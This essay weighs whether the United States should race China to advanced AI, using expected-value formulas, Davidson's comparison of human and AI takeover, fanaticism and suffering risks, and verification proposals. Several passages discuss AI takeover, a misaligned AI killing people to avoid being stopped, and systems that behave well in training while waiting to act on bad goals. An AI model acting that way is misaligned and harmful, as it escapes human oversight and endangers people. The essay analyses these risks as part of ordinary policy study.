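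Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe includes anything that permanently and drastically reduces what humanity could achieve, even if nobody dies, so a permanent tyranny could qualify. People who cite his numbers to show that extinction matters far more than tyranny leave out this part of his argument.

### How much a surviving civilisation might miss

A civilisation might fall far short of its potential even without a tyrant. *Introducing Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025) distinguishes "Surviving", the chance of avoiding extinction or permanent disempowerment this century, from "Flourishing", the value of the future if people survive, as a share of the best future they could achieve. *The basic case for better futures* (MacAskill and Trammell, 2025) multiplies the two to approximate the expected value of the future.

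In MacAskill's main example, which is close to his own view, humanity has an 80 percent chance of surviving, and a typical surviving future is worth 10 percent of the best feasible one. Making survival certain would add 20 percentage points to the chance of a future worth 10 percent, a gain of 2 percent of the best feasible future's value. Making every surviving future as good as possible would add 90 percent of that value in the 80 percent of cases where humanity survives, a gain of 72 percent. The second gain is 36 times as large as the first, and the ratio grows if survival is more likely or typical futures are worse.

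| Chance of survival | Value of a typical surviving future | Gain from certain survival | Gain from the best feasible future |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 2% | 72% |
| 95% | 5% | 0.25% | 90.25% |
| 99% | 1% | 0.01% | 98.01% |

A future that people survive might still rate only ten percent because the best futures, in MacAskill's view, are a narrow target that people are unlikely to reach by default. People often imagine utopia as today's society with more wealth and without its worst flaws, but that could still be far below what is possible. In *Better Futures* (2025), he also treats the value of a future as the product of several factors. If a society achieved 60 percent on each of five factors, such as its treatment of animals and of digital minds, the product would be only about 8 percent.

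A future that realises only a tiny fraction of what is possible doesn't have to be miserable. In *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, one participant warned against imagining such futures as barren or hollow. Today's world without its harm and pain might be one of them, yet most people would be delighted to live in it.

If MacAskill is right, the difference between two human-led futures could matter as much as extinction, but his argument doesn't show that the difference between a Chinese lead and an American one is that large. If an American lead is worth 10 percent of the best future and a Chinese lead 5 percent, a Chinese lead loses half as much value as extinction would. If a Chinese lead is worth 9.5 percent, it loses a twentieth as much as extinction. An American lead might gain hardly any of the 72 percent in his example. The measures he suggests, such as preventing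 small groups from concentrating power and giving AI systems good values that allow for reflection, could matter more than which country leads.

He also expects a world that only just avoids disaster to be worth less than an average surviving world, because it is more likely to be badly coordinated or badly led. A world that raced and survived by luck might be one example. Its survival would still be valuable, but its people might handle later decisions just as recklessly.

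MacAskill thinks the strongest objection is that nobody yet knows how easily people can improve the long-term future in these other ways. He therefore claims only that the two kinds of work have roughly similar priority. He also accepts that special obligations to people alive today generally favour survival.

The argument also depends on the size of the risk. In the discussion *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, a defender of the argument pointed out that if Flourishing is 10 percent, improving it offers more to gain than reducing existential risk as long as that risk is below 90 percent this century, though the argument weakens as the risk rises. On Yudkowsky and Soares's view, it would therefore fail if people kept building superintelligence with present methods. Another participant largely agreed, but worried that misaligned AI might spread through space at nearly the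 speed of light and destroy other civilisations. Losing control would then be worse than the loss of humanity's own future, but only if other civilisations are within reach.

### Whether loss of control is worth nothing

Giving loss of control a value of zero treats it as equivalent to extinction. But misaligned AI might spare people, create something valuable itself, or cause terrible suffering.

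Greenblatt's guess implies that, on average, about half of the people alive would survive a takeover. A powerful AI could give up very little by sparing them. Earth receives only about one two-billionth of the Sun's light, so an AI could leave that share to humanity and use all the rest. A system that cared about people even slightly might do so, but one that didn't care at all would have no reason to give up even that much, and might already have killed many people to prevent them from stopping it.

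AI systems might have good lives, or value knowledge and beauty in ways people would recognise. But if they have no experiences, they could fill the galaxy with machinery that benefits nobody. And if AI systems can suffer, a misaligned one might create vast numbers of suffering workers because that was the most efficient way to reach its goal.

These possibilities change how bad a Chinese lead looks by comparison. Suppose again that an American lead is worth 92 points and a Chinese lead is worth 52.

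| Value of losing control | Harm of a Chinese lead as a share of the harm of losing control |
|---|---|
| −50 | 28% |
| 0 | 43% |
| 20 | 56% |
| 40 | 77% |

Losing control of AI would be better than a Chinese lead if it were worth more than 52 points. Few people who worry about AI would rate it that high, but its value depends on the goals a misaligned system would have, which nobody knows.

### Davidson's comparison of human and AI takeover

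In *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, which he called a rough research note, Davidson (2025) asked whether it would be worse for a person or small group to take over the world with AI's help or for AI to do so by itself. He leaned towards thinking the human takeover would be worse.

Davidson first compares how people and AI systems acquire their values. Evolution often rewarded selfishness and cruelty, and people still gain from them when they can get away with it. Developers reward AI systems for appearing helpful and honest, and can watch them much more closely than society can watch people. He therefore expects a typical AI system to meet human moral standards better than a typical person does.

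Neither a typical AI system nor a typical person would take over the world. An AI takeover would be evidence that training had gone badly wrong. Because the values of AI systems may vary more than those of people, the systems that took over could be much worse than average. Davidson thinks this is only a moderate reason to expect bad values, since developers might fail to make a system accept correction but still give it fairly good goals.

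Davidson also expects people who seize power to be unusually narcissistic, manipulative and callous. Some might want revenge or enjoy cruelty, motives he thinks are less likely in AI. A human ruler could make huge mistakes that a very intelligent AI would avoid, although a ruler who took AI's advice might avoid them too.

On the other side, Davidson argues that a ruler with no rivals and unlimited wealth would have less reason to mistreat anyone. He also argues that developers are likely to do more of their training on automated tasks, which reward systems for finishing work and using resources efficiently, not for being kind. Systems with those drives might use the future for something of almost no value to people.

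Critics pressed this last point in the LessWrong discussion of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*. One thought Davidson was right if alignment is easy and wrong if it is hard, because hard alignment makes an AI takeover more likely and the values of the system that takes over worse. Another argued that a capable system would behave well during training whatever its goals, since good behaviour earns the reward, so training could not distinguish systems with good values from those waiting to act on bad ones. Training also sometimes produces goals that developers never intended. In one example, a system meant to identify tumours learned to identify the rulers in the pictures instead.

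Another critic argued that AI takeover is much more likely than human rule to cause extinction. Human rulers usually want something from other people, even if only fear or admiration, so they would want some people to exist. Even a terrible regime with living subjects might later change. The reply was that conquerors used to need other people's cooperation, but a dictator with advanced AI could replace everyone with machines that he found more entertaining and obedient.

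Some participants also considered what would happen far from the dictator. One thought that even a cruel ruler would rarely care much about other galaxies, so people there might live well. Another expected a power-seeking ruler to claim those galaxies and use their energy to keep himself alive for as long as physics allowed. If most future people live far from Earth, what the ruler does with other galaxies could matter more than how he treats the people around him.

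Davidson's comparison doesn't apply directly to a Chinese-led transition, because he compares AI with a person who chose to seize the world, while the CCP is an existing party with about 100 million members. The danger of such a seizure also exists in the United States, and one commenter wasn't confident that it would be good even for the American government to control the world through AGI. Davidson's argument is strongest for whichever country has the most concentrated power.

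### Futures worse than extinction

Some futures might contain so much suffering that it would be better if nobody existed. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* argues that the worst of these futures may come from fanatics with controllable AI rather than from misaligned AI. A misaligned system might have no reason to keep hurting people once they were out of its way. A fanatic who believed his enemies deserved endless pain would have one, and obedient machines could carry out the punishment with few resources.

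The essay defines fanaticism as absolute certainty combined with a division of humanity into good and evil groups and a willingness to use any means. According to the essay, such ideologies were a major cause of eight of the ten deadliest episodes of intentional mass killing since 1800. The essay also expresses doubt that a wise AI adviser would cure a fanatic. If a fanatical ruler most wanted to hear that he had been right all along, an AI that served his wishes might protect his beliefs and try to make the world fit them.

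Even a small chance of mass torture can change the ranking. Suppose extinction is worth 0 points and a permanent dictatorship is usually worth 20, but the dictatorship could turn into a future of mass torture worth −1,000. If the probability of that is about 2 percent, the dictatorship is no better on average than extinction. Nobody has a reliable estimate of how likely or how bad such a future would be, so someone who gives great weight to suffering could reasonably reach a very different conclusion from Parfit's.

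This concern applies less to today's CCP than to several other regimes. The essay lists only Iran, North Korea and Afghanistan as clearly under fanatical rule, and together they have about 2 percent of the world's population and 0.5 percent of its economic output. According to the essay, the CCP has replaced Mao's fanaticism with pragmatic technocracy, although the party still enforces ideological conformity. The greater worry is who might inherit a permanent Chinese state. Less than 25 years passed between the founding of the Nazi party and the Holocaust, so present leaders are a poor guide to what an ideology or a government may become.

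Democracies have also supported terrible violence. In the comments on *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, a Chinese-Indonesian sociologist cited the anti-communist killings in Indonesia in 1965 and 1966, which took between 500,000 and a million lives, with encouragement and intelligence support from Western powers. A co-author of the essay agreed that the United States bore substantial responsibility, but attributed its role to fanatical anti-communism and argued that elections, courts and a free press help democracies recognise such crimes. Another commenter noted that Marxists similarly excuse communist crimes as failures to follow communist principles. The better evidence for democracy is that Americans could later read declassified documents about the killings and condemn their government's part in them, though this came too late to help the victims.

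Threats between powers could cause extreme suffering even if nobody wanted it for its own sake. Suppose two states with advanced AI can't defeat each other, and one threatens to torture prisoners or digital minds unless the other gives way. To make the threat believable, it might build a system that carries out the punishment automatically. If the other state has already committed to never yielding to threats, the torture happens even though neither side gains from it. Each state has an incentive to commit first, much as each driver in Russell's game of chicken might try to lock the steering wheel before the other does.

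*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* argues that fanatics make this problem worse because other states believe fanatics' threats more readily than their promises. If the United States and China shared power, a single ruler would be less likely to control everything, but the two countries could still threaten each other. Even a state that controlled only a small part of a very large civilisation could cause suffering on a huge scale.

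### A survey on eternal punishment

*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* surveyed 3,082 adults in six countries to find out how common the wish for endless punishment is, and analysed the answers of 1,084 who passed its checks. The survey asked whether people should create hell if it didn't exist, whether the world should have a system that makes deserving people feel unbearable pain forever, and whether respondents would create such a system themselves.

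Respondents counted as consistent supporters only if they agreed with one of these statements and also said that the most evil people should suffer forever and that at least 1 percent of humanity deserved unbearable pain forever.

| Statement | US, UK and Pakistan | China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey |
|---|---|---|
| People should create hell if it doesn't exist | 11–14% | 19–25% |
| The world should have such a system | 8–11% | 19–24% |
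| I would create such a system if I could | 7–11% | 16–23% |

The figures were about 16 to 19 percent for China alone and about 10 to 14 percent for the United States. Most Chinese respondents were atheists or agnostics, so this is the opposite of what the expectation that belief in hell makes Americans more punitive would suggest.

But the difference between the two countries is quite weak evidence. If the 1,084 people were spread evenly over the six countries, each sample would have only about 180 people, and a gap of five or six points could easily arise by chance. The American and British respondents also came from one online service, Prolific, while those in the other four countries came from another, Positly. In the American Prolific sample, 39 percent were atheists or agnostics, compared with about 14 percent in a separate American sample from Positly, which was much closer to the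 general population. People who wanted to create hell tended to score higher on some measures of religious commitment, so the American figure may be too low.

Many answers were also inconsistent. Between 51 and 57 percent of respondents in China, Pakistan, Saudi Arabia and Turkey agreed with the statement about hell, compared with 18 to 20 percent in the United States and Britain, but far fewer gave matching answers to the other questions. Some may have hurried through the survey to earn money and meant only that they disliked evil people. Translation could also have changed the meaning.

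Even from perfect figures, we could infer little about what either country's leaders would do with advanced AI, since those leaders are not a random sample of the public. The survey found supporters of eternal punishment in every country, which is some reason to worry about letting any one person hold absolute power. It gives much less reason to prefer an American ruler to a Chinese one.

### How the ranking depends on moral views

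Someone who counts only people now alive would reject Bostrom's argument, because it depends on people who don't exist yet. Extinction would still be terrible, since it would kill about 8 billion people, most of whom would probably prefer life under the CCP to death. But it would matter much less whether the CCP's rule lasted 80 years or forever, unless AI also let people live far longer. A Chinese lead would also take less freedom from the 1.4 billion people in China, who already live under the party, than from people elsewhere.

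This view gives more weight to the harm from delay. Roughly 60 million people die each year, or about 0.75 percent of everyone alive. If advanced AI could have saved all of them, a one-year delay would have to lower the risk of extinction by at least 0.75 percentage points to save more lives than it lost. If losing control of AI would kill only half of humanity, the delay would have to lower the risk of losing control by about 1.5 points. These are much stricter tests than Bostrom's, though a delay that made AI much safer could still pass them. AI probably couldn't prevent every death in its first year, so the reductions needed would be smaller.

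Giving freedom value of its own lowers the value of a comfortable dictatorship. Suppose a free future is worth 100 points, 50 for welfare and 50 for freedom. A permanent regime that kept its people healthy and content might then earn 45 points for welfare and none for freedom. Extinction would earn nothing for either, so it would still be worse. To prefer extinction, as Eleanor Roosevelt said she would, a person has to think that a lack of freedom outweighs everything good in people's lives.

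Valuing freedom also isn't a general reason to prefer loss of control to Chinese rule, because people under misaligned AI would be unfree too. Some people also value freedom much less than others do. A commenter on *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?* considered a fair distribution of wealth at least 100 times as important as American-style free speech. Someone with those priorities might prefer a Chinese lead to an American one if China were more likely to share the gains from AI.

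The choice between human-led futures may matter more to someone who believes in moral truths. If such truths exist and people discover them by arguing freely, the difference in value between an open society and a comfortable dictatorship might be most of the value of MacAskill's best feasible future. MacAskill's argument doesn't require moral truths, though, because people who deny them can still want future generations to act on the values those generations would hold after careful thought.

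This belief favours an American lead only if American society would stay open and act on what it learned. It is also a strong reason to avoid extinction, which would leave no people to make discoveries. A closed regime's AI advisers might discover moral truths faster than any free society could, but its rulers could order them to keep quiet, and then nobody else could hear the argument.

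## How the risk estimates change the conclusion

One calculation can combine the moral ranking with the risk estimates. A future in which people keep control of AI and the United States leads is worth 1. A future in which people keep control and China leads is worth *v*, and loss of control is worth 0. On the earlier scale, where a free future earned 100 points and a permanent dictatorship 20, someone who is sure that an American lead brings freedom and a Chinese lead brings dictatorship has a *v* of 0.2. (In the race models, 1 − *v* is enmity.)

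Four probabilities complete the calculation. If the United States races, *r* is the chance that people lose control, and *a* is the chance that China leads if they keep it. If the United States holds back, the same two chances are *r*′ and *b*. Racing is then worth

(1 − *r*)(1 − *a*(1 − *v*)).

The first bracket is the chance that people keep control. The second is the average value of the future if they do, because China leads with probability *a* and its lead costs 1 − *v*. Restraint is better when

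(1 − *r*′)(1 − *b*(1 − *v*)) > (1 − *r*)(1 − *a*(1 − *v*)).

Solving for *v* gives a break-even value. Provided that (1 − *r*′)*b* is larger than (1 − *r*)*a*, restraint is better when

*v* > 1 − (*r* − *r*′) / ((1 − *r*′)*b* − (1 − *r*)*a*).

### Three illustrations

Suppose China has a 10 percent chance of leading if the United States races and a 40 percent chance if it holds back. These figures and the risks below are illustrative, because published estimates rarely separate the risk with racing from the risk without it.

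| Risk if the US races | Risk if it holds back | Restraint is better if *v* is above |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3% | 0.93 |
| 20% | 10% | 0.64 |
| 50% | 25% | 0 |

In the first case, a Chinese lead has to be almost as good as an American one for restraint to make sense. Even if restraint removed the whole 5 percent risk, *v* would have to be above 0.84. In the last case, restraint is better for anyone who thinks a Chinese-led future is at all better than losing control.

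Restraint roughly halves the risk in all three cases, but it raises the chance of keeping control by very different proportions. That chance rises from 95 to 97 percent in the first case, a gain of about a fiftieth, and from 50 to 75 percent in the last, a gain of half. In every case, restraint also lowers the chance that the United States leads, if people keep control, from 90 to 60 percent. For someone who gives a Chinese lead no value, the chance of keeping control must rise by half to make up for that, which happens only in the last case.

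Views about the United States matter most in the middle case. Someone who values an American lead at 92 points and a Chinese lead at 52 has a *v* of 0.57, so racing is better. If he becomes more worried about an American dictatorship and lowers his value for an American lead to 76, his *v* rises to 0.68 and restraint is better, although his opinion of China hasn't changed.

His view of loss of control can have the same effect, because this scale defines zero as the value of losing control. If he keeps the original figures of 92 and 52 but lowers the value of losing control from 0 points to −50, *v* rises from 0.57 to 0.72, and restraint is better.

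### How much restraint helps China

The conclusion depends heavily on the 40 percent figure for *b*. The next table gives the break-even value of *v* for other values of *b*, with *a* held at 10 percent.

| Chance that China leads under restraint (*b*) | Risk falls from 5% to 3% | From 20% to 10% | From 50% to 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −9 | −9 | −9 |
| 20% | 0.80 | 0 | −1.5 |
| 40% | 0.93 | 0.64 | 0 |
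| 70% | 0.97 | 0.82 | 0.47 |
| 100% | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.64 |

In the top row, restraint doesn't help China at all, so almost everyone should prefer restraint, however small the reduction in risk. In the bottom row, restraint guarantees a Chinese lead, and even halving a 50 percent risk is not enough to justify it for someone with a *v* of 0.57. Two people who agree about the danger of AI and the character of the CCP can therefore still disagree about restraint, because only one of them expects China to catch up.

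### If the risk depends on who leads

The analysis so far assumes that the risk is the same whichever country leads. Amodei thinks Chinese projects would be more careless, while Shih's account of the party's wish for brakes on AI suggests they might be more careful. To account for this possible difference, let *a* and *b* be the chances that China leads, regardless of whether people keep control. In the middle case, suppose the risk under an American lead is still 20 percent with racing and 10 percent with restraint, but the risk under a Chinese lead does not depend on what the United States does.

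| Risk under a Chinese lead | Restraint is better if *v* is above |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.60 |
| 10% | 0.67 |
| 20% | 0.75 |
| 30% | 0.86 |
| 40% | 1 |

If the risk of losing control of Chinese systems is 40 percent, the total risk is 22 percent with or without American restraint. Restraint makes American systems safer but also makes China more likely to build the decisive ones, and these effects cancel out. Above 40 percent, restraint makes loss of control more likely. In the low-risk case, the threshold is 9 percent.

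Optimism about Chinese caution changes the conclusion less. Even if Chinese developers never lost control of AI, the break-even value would be 0.60, close to the original 0.64. It matters more whether they would respond to American restraint by taking more care. The original figure assumes that they would halve their risk from 20 to 10 percent. If their risk stayed at 20 percent, the break-even value would be 0.75.

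None of this changes the break-even value in the high-risk case. If the American risk falls from 50 to 25 percent, restraint is better for any *v* above 0, as long as China's risk is fixed and below 100 percent.

### When a Chinese lead is worse than losing control

Some people would put *v* below 0 because they think a permanent dictatorship could be worse than no human future. If *v* is −0.5 and *b* is 40 percent, racing is better than restraint in all three cases. Even when racing brings a 50 percent risk, its value is 0.43, compared with 0.30 for restraint.

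Restraint that raises the chance of a Chinese lead only to 20 percent is still better than racing in the high-risk case, where it is worth 0.53. The people who most fear a Chinese lead therefore have the strongest reason to look for safety measures that don't help China.

If *v* is below −1.5 and China has a 40 percent chance of leading, futures in which people keep control of AI are worse on average than losing control. Research that made AI easier to control would then do more harm than good. Anyone who sets *v* that low but still wants AI to be controllable should probably reconsider whether the number reflects their view.

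### Where the main positions fall

Aschenbrenner has a low *v* because he fears that a dictator could use superintelligence to rule forever, and a high *b* because he expects China to compete hard. He also thinks a large lead makes development safer, so he might deny that restraint lowers the risk at all. Racing is clearly better under those estimates. But if the leader wouldn't use its extra time for safety, *r* is higher than he thinks, and racing could stop being the better choice.

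*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) reports a higher estimate from Amodei, who has put the chance that something goes catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization" at 10 to 25 percent. He also argued in his essay "The Adolescence of Technology" that authoritarian countries would keep going if democratic ones stopped (the essay is discussed in Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*). If the risk with racing is his upper figure of 25 percent and *v* is 0.2, a policy that raised the chance of a Chinese lead from 10 to 40 percent would be worse than racing even if it removed the entire risk.

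The physicist Max Tegmark rejects the idea that anyone can win the AI race. In Tegmark (2024), *The Hopium Wars*, he criticises a plan that Amodei put forward that year. Under this plan, a coalition of democracies would develop AI quickly, deny rivals the chips they need, and build military superiority. It would share the benefits with countries that supported it, until its adversaries gave up competing and accepted the same terms.

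Tegmark calls this a suicide race because both countries would lose disastrously as soon as either one finished, whereas an ordinary arms race leaves the winner ahead. He thinks developers are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it, so the first AGI would probably overthrow the country that built it along with its rivals. According to him, Amodei and Aschenbrenner agree that such systems could take over and differ from him only in predicting that humans will keep control. He challenges anyone with a workable plan for control to publish it. He argues that keeping such a plan secret would be against a company's own interest, since losing the race to a rival with safe AI is better than losing the planet.

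His argument corresponds to an *r* close to 1. Suppose racing brings a 95 percent risk and restraint a 90 percent risk. Restraint then doubles the chance of keeping control, from 5 to 10 percent. If *a* is 10 percent and *b* is 40 percent, restraint is better for any *v* above −0.43. But the gain depends on restraint lowering the risk. If China would build the same uncontrollable system a year later, *r*′ is about equal to *r* and American restraint achieves very little. One commenter on the essay made the same point, saying that the way to win is to reach an agreement, rather than simply to decline to race.

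Tegmark answers that no government has an interest in building something it can't control. He wants each country to allow "tool AI", which people can control and use for particular purposes. He wants AGI kept off the market until its developers can give numerical safety guarantees, as makers of jet engines do. He expects China to adopt such rules in its own interest, as it has done for drugs and aircraft. This is still a prediction, because China's binding AI rules so far mostly cover other harms.

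Yudkowsky and Soares also put *r* close to 1 if developers use present methods. Scher and colleagues, who work at the same institute, estimate that the nearest Chinese company might catch up only about six months into an American pause. They think even a pact between the United States and China would fail within a couple of years unless other countries also had to obey it. In their view, only a global halt, not unilateral restraint, would change the risk much.

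They also say that a 10 percent chance of extinction would be enough to justify a halt, because society accepts only far smaller risks from nuclear plants. But making a nuclear plant safer doesn't raise the chance that a dictatorship will lead the world, and a halt might. Under the formula, a 10 percent risk therefore doesn't justify a halt for everyone. If a halt cut the risk from 10 to 2 percent but raised the chance of a Chinese lead from 10 to 40 percent, it would be better only for people with a *v* above about 0.74.

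For people who think the two states are about equally dangerous, *v* is close to 1. The chance of a Chinese lead then hardly matters, and they should favour any policy that lowers the total risk of losing control. Someone in Nigeria or Brazil who expects little from either government could hold this view without admiring the CCP.

A commenter on Tegmark's essay thought the deepest disagreement was over whether loss of control or lasting authoritarianism is the greater danger. The commenter guessed that Amodei puts the chance of lasting authoritarianism at 50 to 75 percent if nobody acts to prevent it. Amodei has not confirmed this, but it would help explain his position. If restraint gives China a 70 percent chance of leading, halving a 20 percent risk is worthwhile only when *v* is above 0.82.

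### What a winner would do with a short lead

The calculation treats "the United States leads" as a final outcome. In *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, the essayist Gwern asks what happens next. If the United States built AGI a year or two before China, China would know that AGI was possible, could copy or steal much of the method, and would have strong reason to hurry. Gwern wants people who favour racing to say what they would do before China builds its own.

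Gwern lists some options for the United States if it builds AGI first. It could hack Chinese AI projects on a huge scale, or ask the United Nations to ban rival systems and approve air strikes on China. It could share the technology to appease China, or do nothing and enjoy a year of rapid growth until Chinese systems arrived. Gwern doubts that governments would carry out the drastic options when the time came. He also thinks that asking the AGI for a better idea is not a plan if its best suggestions are ones people have already refused to follow.

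Gwern's precedent is the atomic bomb. The Manhattan Project began as a race against Germany, and he argues that its leaders should have reconsidered once they knew there was no serious rival. Building the bomb made the Soviet Union want one. The mathematician John von Neumann favoured attacking Moscow at once. Gwern thinks this could, at least in theory, have preserved the American monopoly on the bomb, but the United States was never going to do it.

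Aschenbrenner would offer China a settlement once the United States had a decisive strategic advantage. That depends on a short lead producing such an advantage and on a president being willing to use it. Amodei suggests that the leader could use the time its lead provides to work on safety. This doesn't require conquest, but China would still have AGI a year or two later.

Gwern's question affects the result. Suppose that either country's lead has only a 25 percent chance of lasting, and that otherwise the two countries end up sharing power, which is worth 0.8. If a lasting Chinese lead is worth 0.2, gaining the lead first is worth 0.85 to the United States, and China gaining it first is worth 0.65. The effective *v* is the ratio of the second value to the first, which is 0.76 instead of 0.2. This is above the break-even value of 0.64 in the middle case, so the better policy changes from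 racing to restraint.

The essay *Contain and verify*, by a former member of OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, also argues that being first would not end the competition, and proposes containment and verification as better aims. A winner who wanted to stay ahead would have to find out what rivals were training and stop dangerous projects. The ability to monitor rivals would also make an agreement easier to trust, so a government could invest in monitoring before deciding whether to race.

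### Decisions that cost a few months

Most real decisions are much smaller than a choice between racing and giving up. For example, a law that delays each new model by a month or two might raise the chance of a Chinese lead from 10 to 12 percent. With the inputs used for Amodei, a 25 percent risk of losing control and a *v* of 0.2, such a law is worthwhile if it lowers that risk by at least 1.3 percentage points, to 23.7 percent or less.

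With these inputs, removing one percentage point of risk justifies accepting about 1.5 extra points in the chance of a Chinese lead. It is therefore consistent to reject a long unilateral pause while supporting many short delays, which is close to Amodei's current position. But if the short delays add up to a year and developers learn little from them, the United States will have lost most of its lead for little benefit.

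*Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) compares plans that need different amounts of political support. With strong international cooperation, which allows about ten years of careful work, Greenblatt puts the risk of AI takeover at 7 percent. If hardly anyone makes an effort, he puts it at 75 percent. Between these extremes, the American government might secure one to three years for safety work, or a company might use its lead of two to nine months for it. With still less support, a small team inside a company might get some computing power to reduce the risk.

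Greenblatt's international plan would be better than almost no effort for anyone with a *v* above about 0.25, even if the plan made a Chinese lead certain. But governments can't simply choose the 7 percent risk. Greenblatt concludes that most effort should go to the plans that depend on AI companies, because they are more likely to happen.

### Limits that both countries could check

An agreement that slowed both countries equally could lower *r* without raising *b*. The most detailed proposal is "AI 2040: Plan A", published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit led by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo. In its scenario, the two governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Kokotajlo considers it the least bad plan he knows of, according to *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

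Under the plan described in *Introducing Plan A* (Alexander, 2026), inspectors would track every new advanced AI chip from the factory, since only a few companies can design or make them. Sales records and the large size of data centres would help the governments trace existing chips, and the plan's developers estimate that the governments could find 98.5 percent of them. The chips would go to licensed data centres, where each country could audit the other's work. Both countries would then raise the permitted level of AI ability at the same pace. They would pause for about ten years at roughly the level of the best human experts, while AI systems at that level helped to solve alignment.

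Alexander argues that China might accept the plan because it is behind and an enforced tie would improve its position. That improvement is also the main objection in Washington. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* points out that the plan attracts Beijing by giving Chinese companies access to algorithms and time to catch up. But an agreement that preserved a decisive American advantage would look like containment to Beijing. Inspections can show whether each country is keeping its promises, but can't settle which country should be ahead. The forum critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* adds that the plan has no real procedures for making joint decisions.

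The other great difficulty is cheating. The plan assumes that China might hide the remaining 1.5 percent of its chips and use them for a secret military project. Its developers calculate that this project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage, but *Additional research for Plan A* says that team members had different intuitions about covert projects and that substantial uncertainty remains.

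Better algorithms would make cheating easier. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. Their draft treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and leave those below 10²² unmonitored. At that rate, in a little over four years an unmonitored run could match what the smallest banned run achieves today. Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict AI research as well, and they think this is enforceable because perhaps only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

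Restricting research has its own drawbacks. In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, one commenter wanted heavy penalties for spreading new methods, since a sufficiently efficient algorithm could run on ordinary hardware. Kokotajlo replied that secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge whether AI systems were safe. Another participant asked what would happen if only the two governments knew such an algorithm. Each could run it secretly and would know that the other could too.

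In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack (2025) finds workable ways to check some kinds of agreement, but expects severe political resistance to inspecting AI in weapons and other mobile devices. Large data centres, where training takes place, are easier to find than software in a drone, so checks on training could succeed while military uses remained mostly secret.

An agreement might not last. Alexander notes that the American–Russian nuclear treaties lasted for decades before Russia's war in Ukraine ended them, while the nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years. He therefore wants to make quick use of the time an agreement provides. Enforcement could also be dangerous. If diplomacy and sanctions failed, Scher and colleagues would let countries disrupt a forbidden project by other means, and doing that to a nuclear power could start a war. The formula leaves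 out both this danger and the danger that racing will provoke an attack.

The value of attempting an agreement depends heavily on what happens if it fails. Suppose racing brings a 20 percent risk and a 10 percent chance of a Chinese lead, and *v* is 0.2. An agreement that held would cut the risk to 8 percent and leave the chance of a Chinese lead unchanged. If the agreement failed, the risk would return to 20 percent. The chance of a Chinese lead would rise to 12 percent if the United States discovered the cheating early, and to 40 percent if it did so late.

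| Chance that China leads if the agreement holds | Chance of success needed if cheating is found early | If it is found late |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 63% |
| 20% | 26% | 84% |

The second row allows for Friedman's objection that Beijing would accept only terms that helped it catch up. If inspectors can catch cheating early, even an agreement that will probably fail is worth trying. If they can't, the United States should be fairly confident of success before it slows down. Better inspection methods therefore make an agreement more likely to hold and reduce the harm if it fails.

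The Carnegie Endowment thinks binding, enforceable agreements are probably not possible now, so it proposes a less ambitious approach called "AI safety in parallel". Each country would reduce the risks of its own AI for the sake of its own security, whatever the other did, and the two would talk about making both countries' systems safer. Neither would have to trust the other's promises. This approach would do little about risks that a country accepts to stay ahead, but many precautions shorten a lead by only days or weeks, and either government could require those without waiting for the other.
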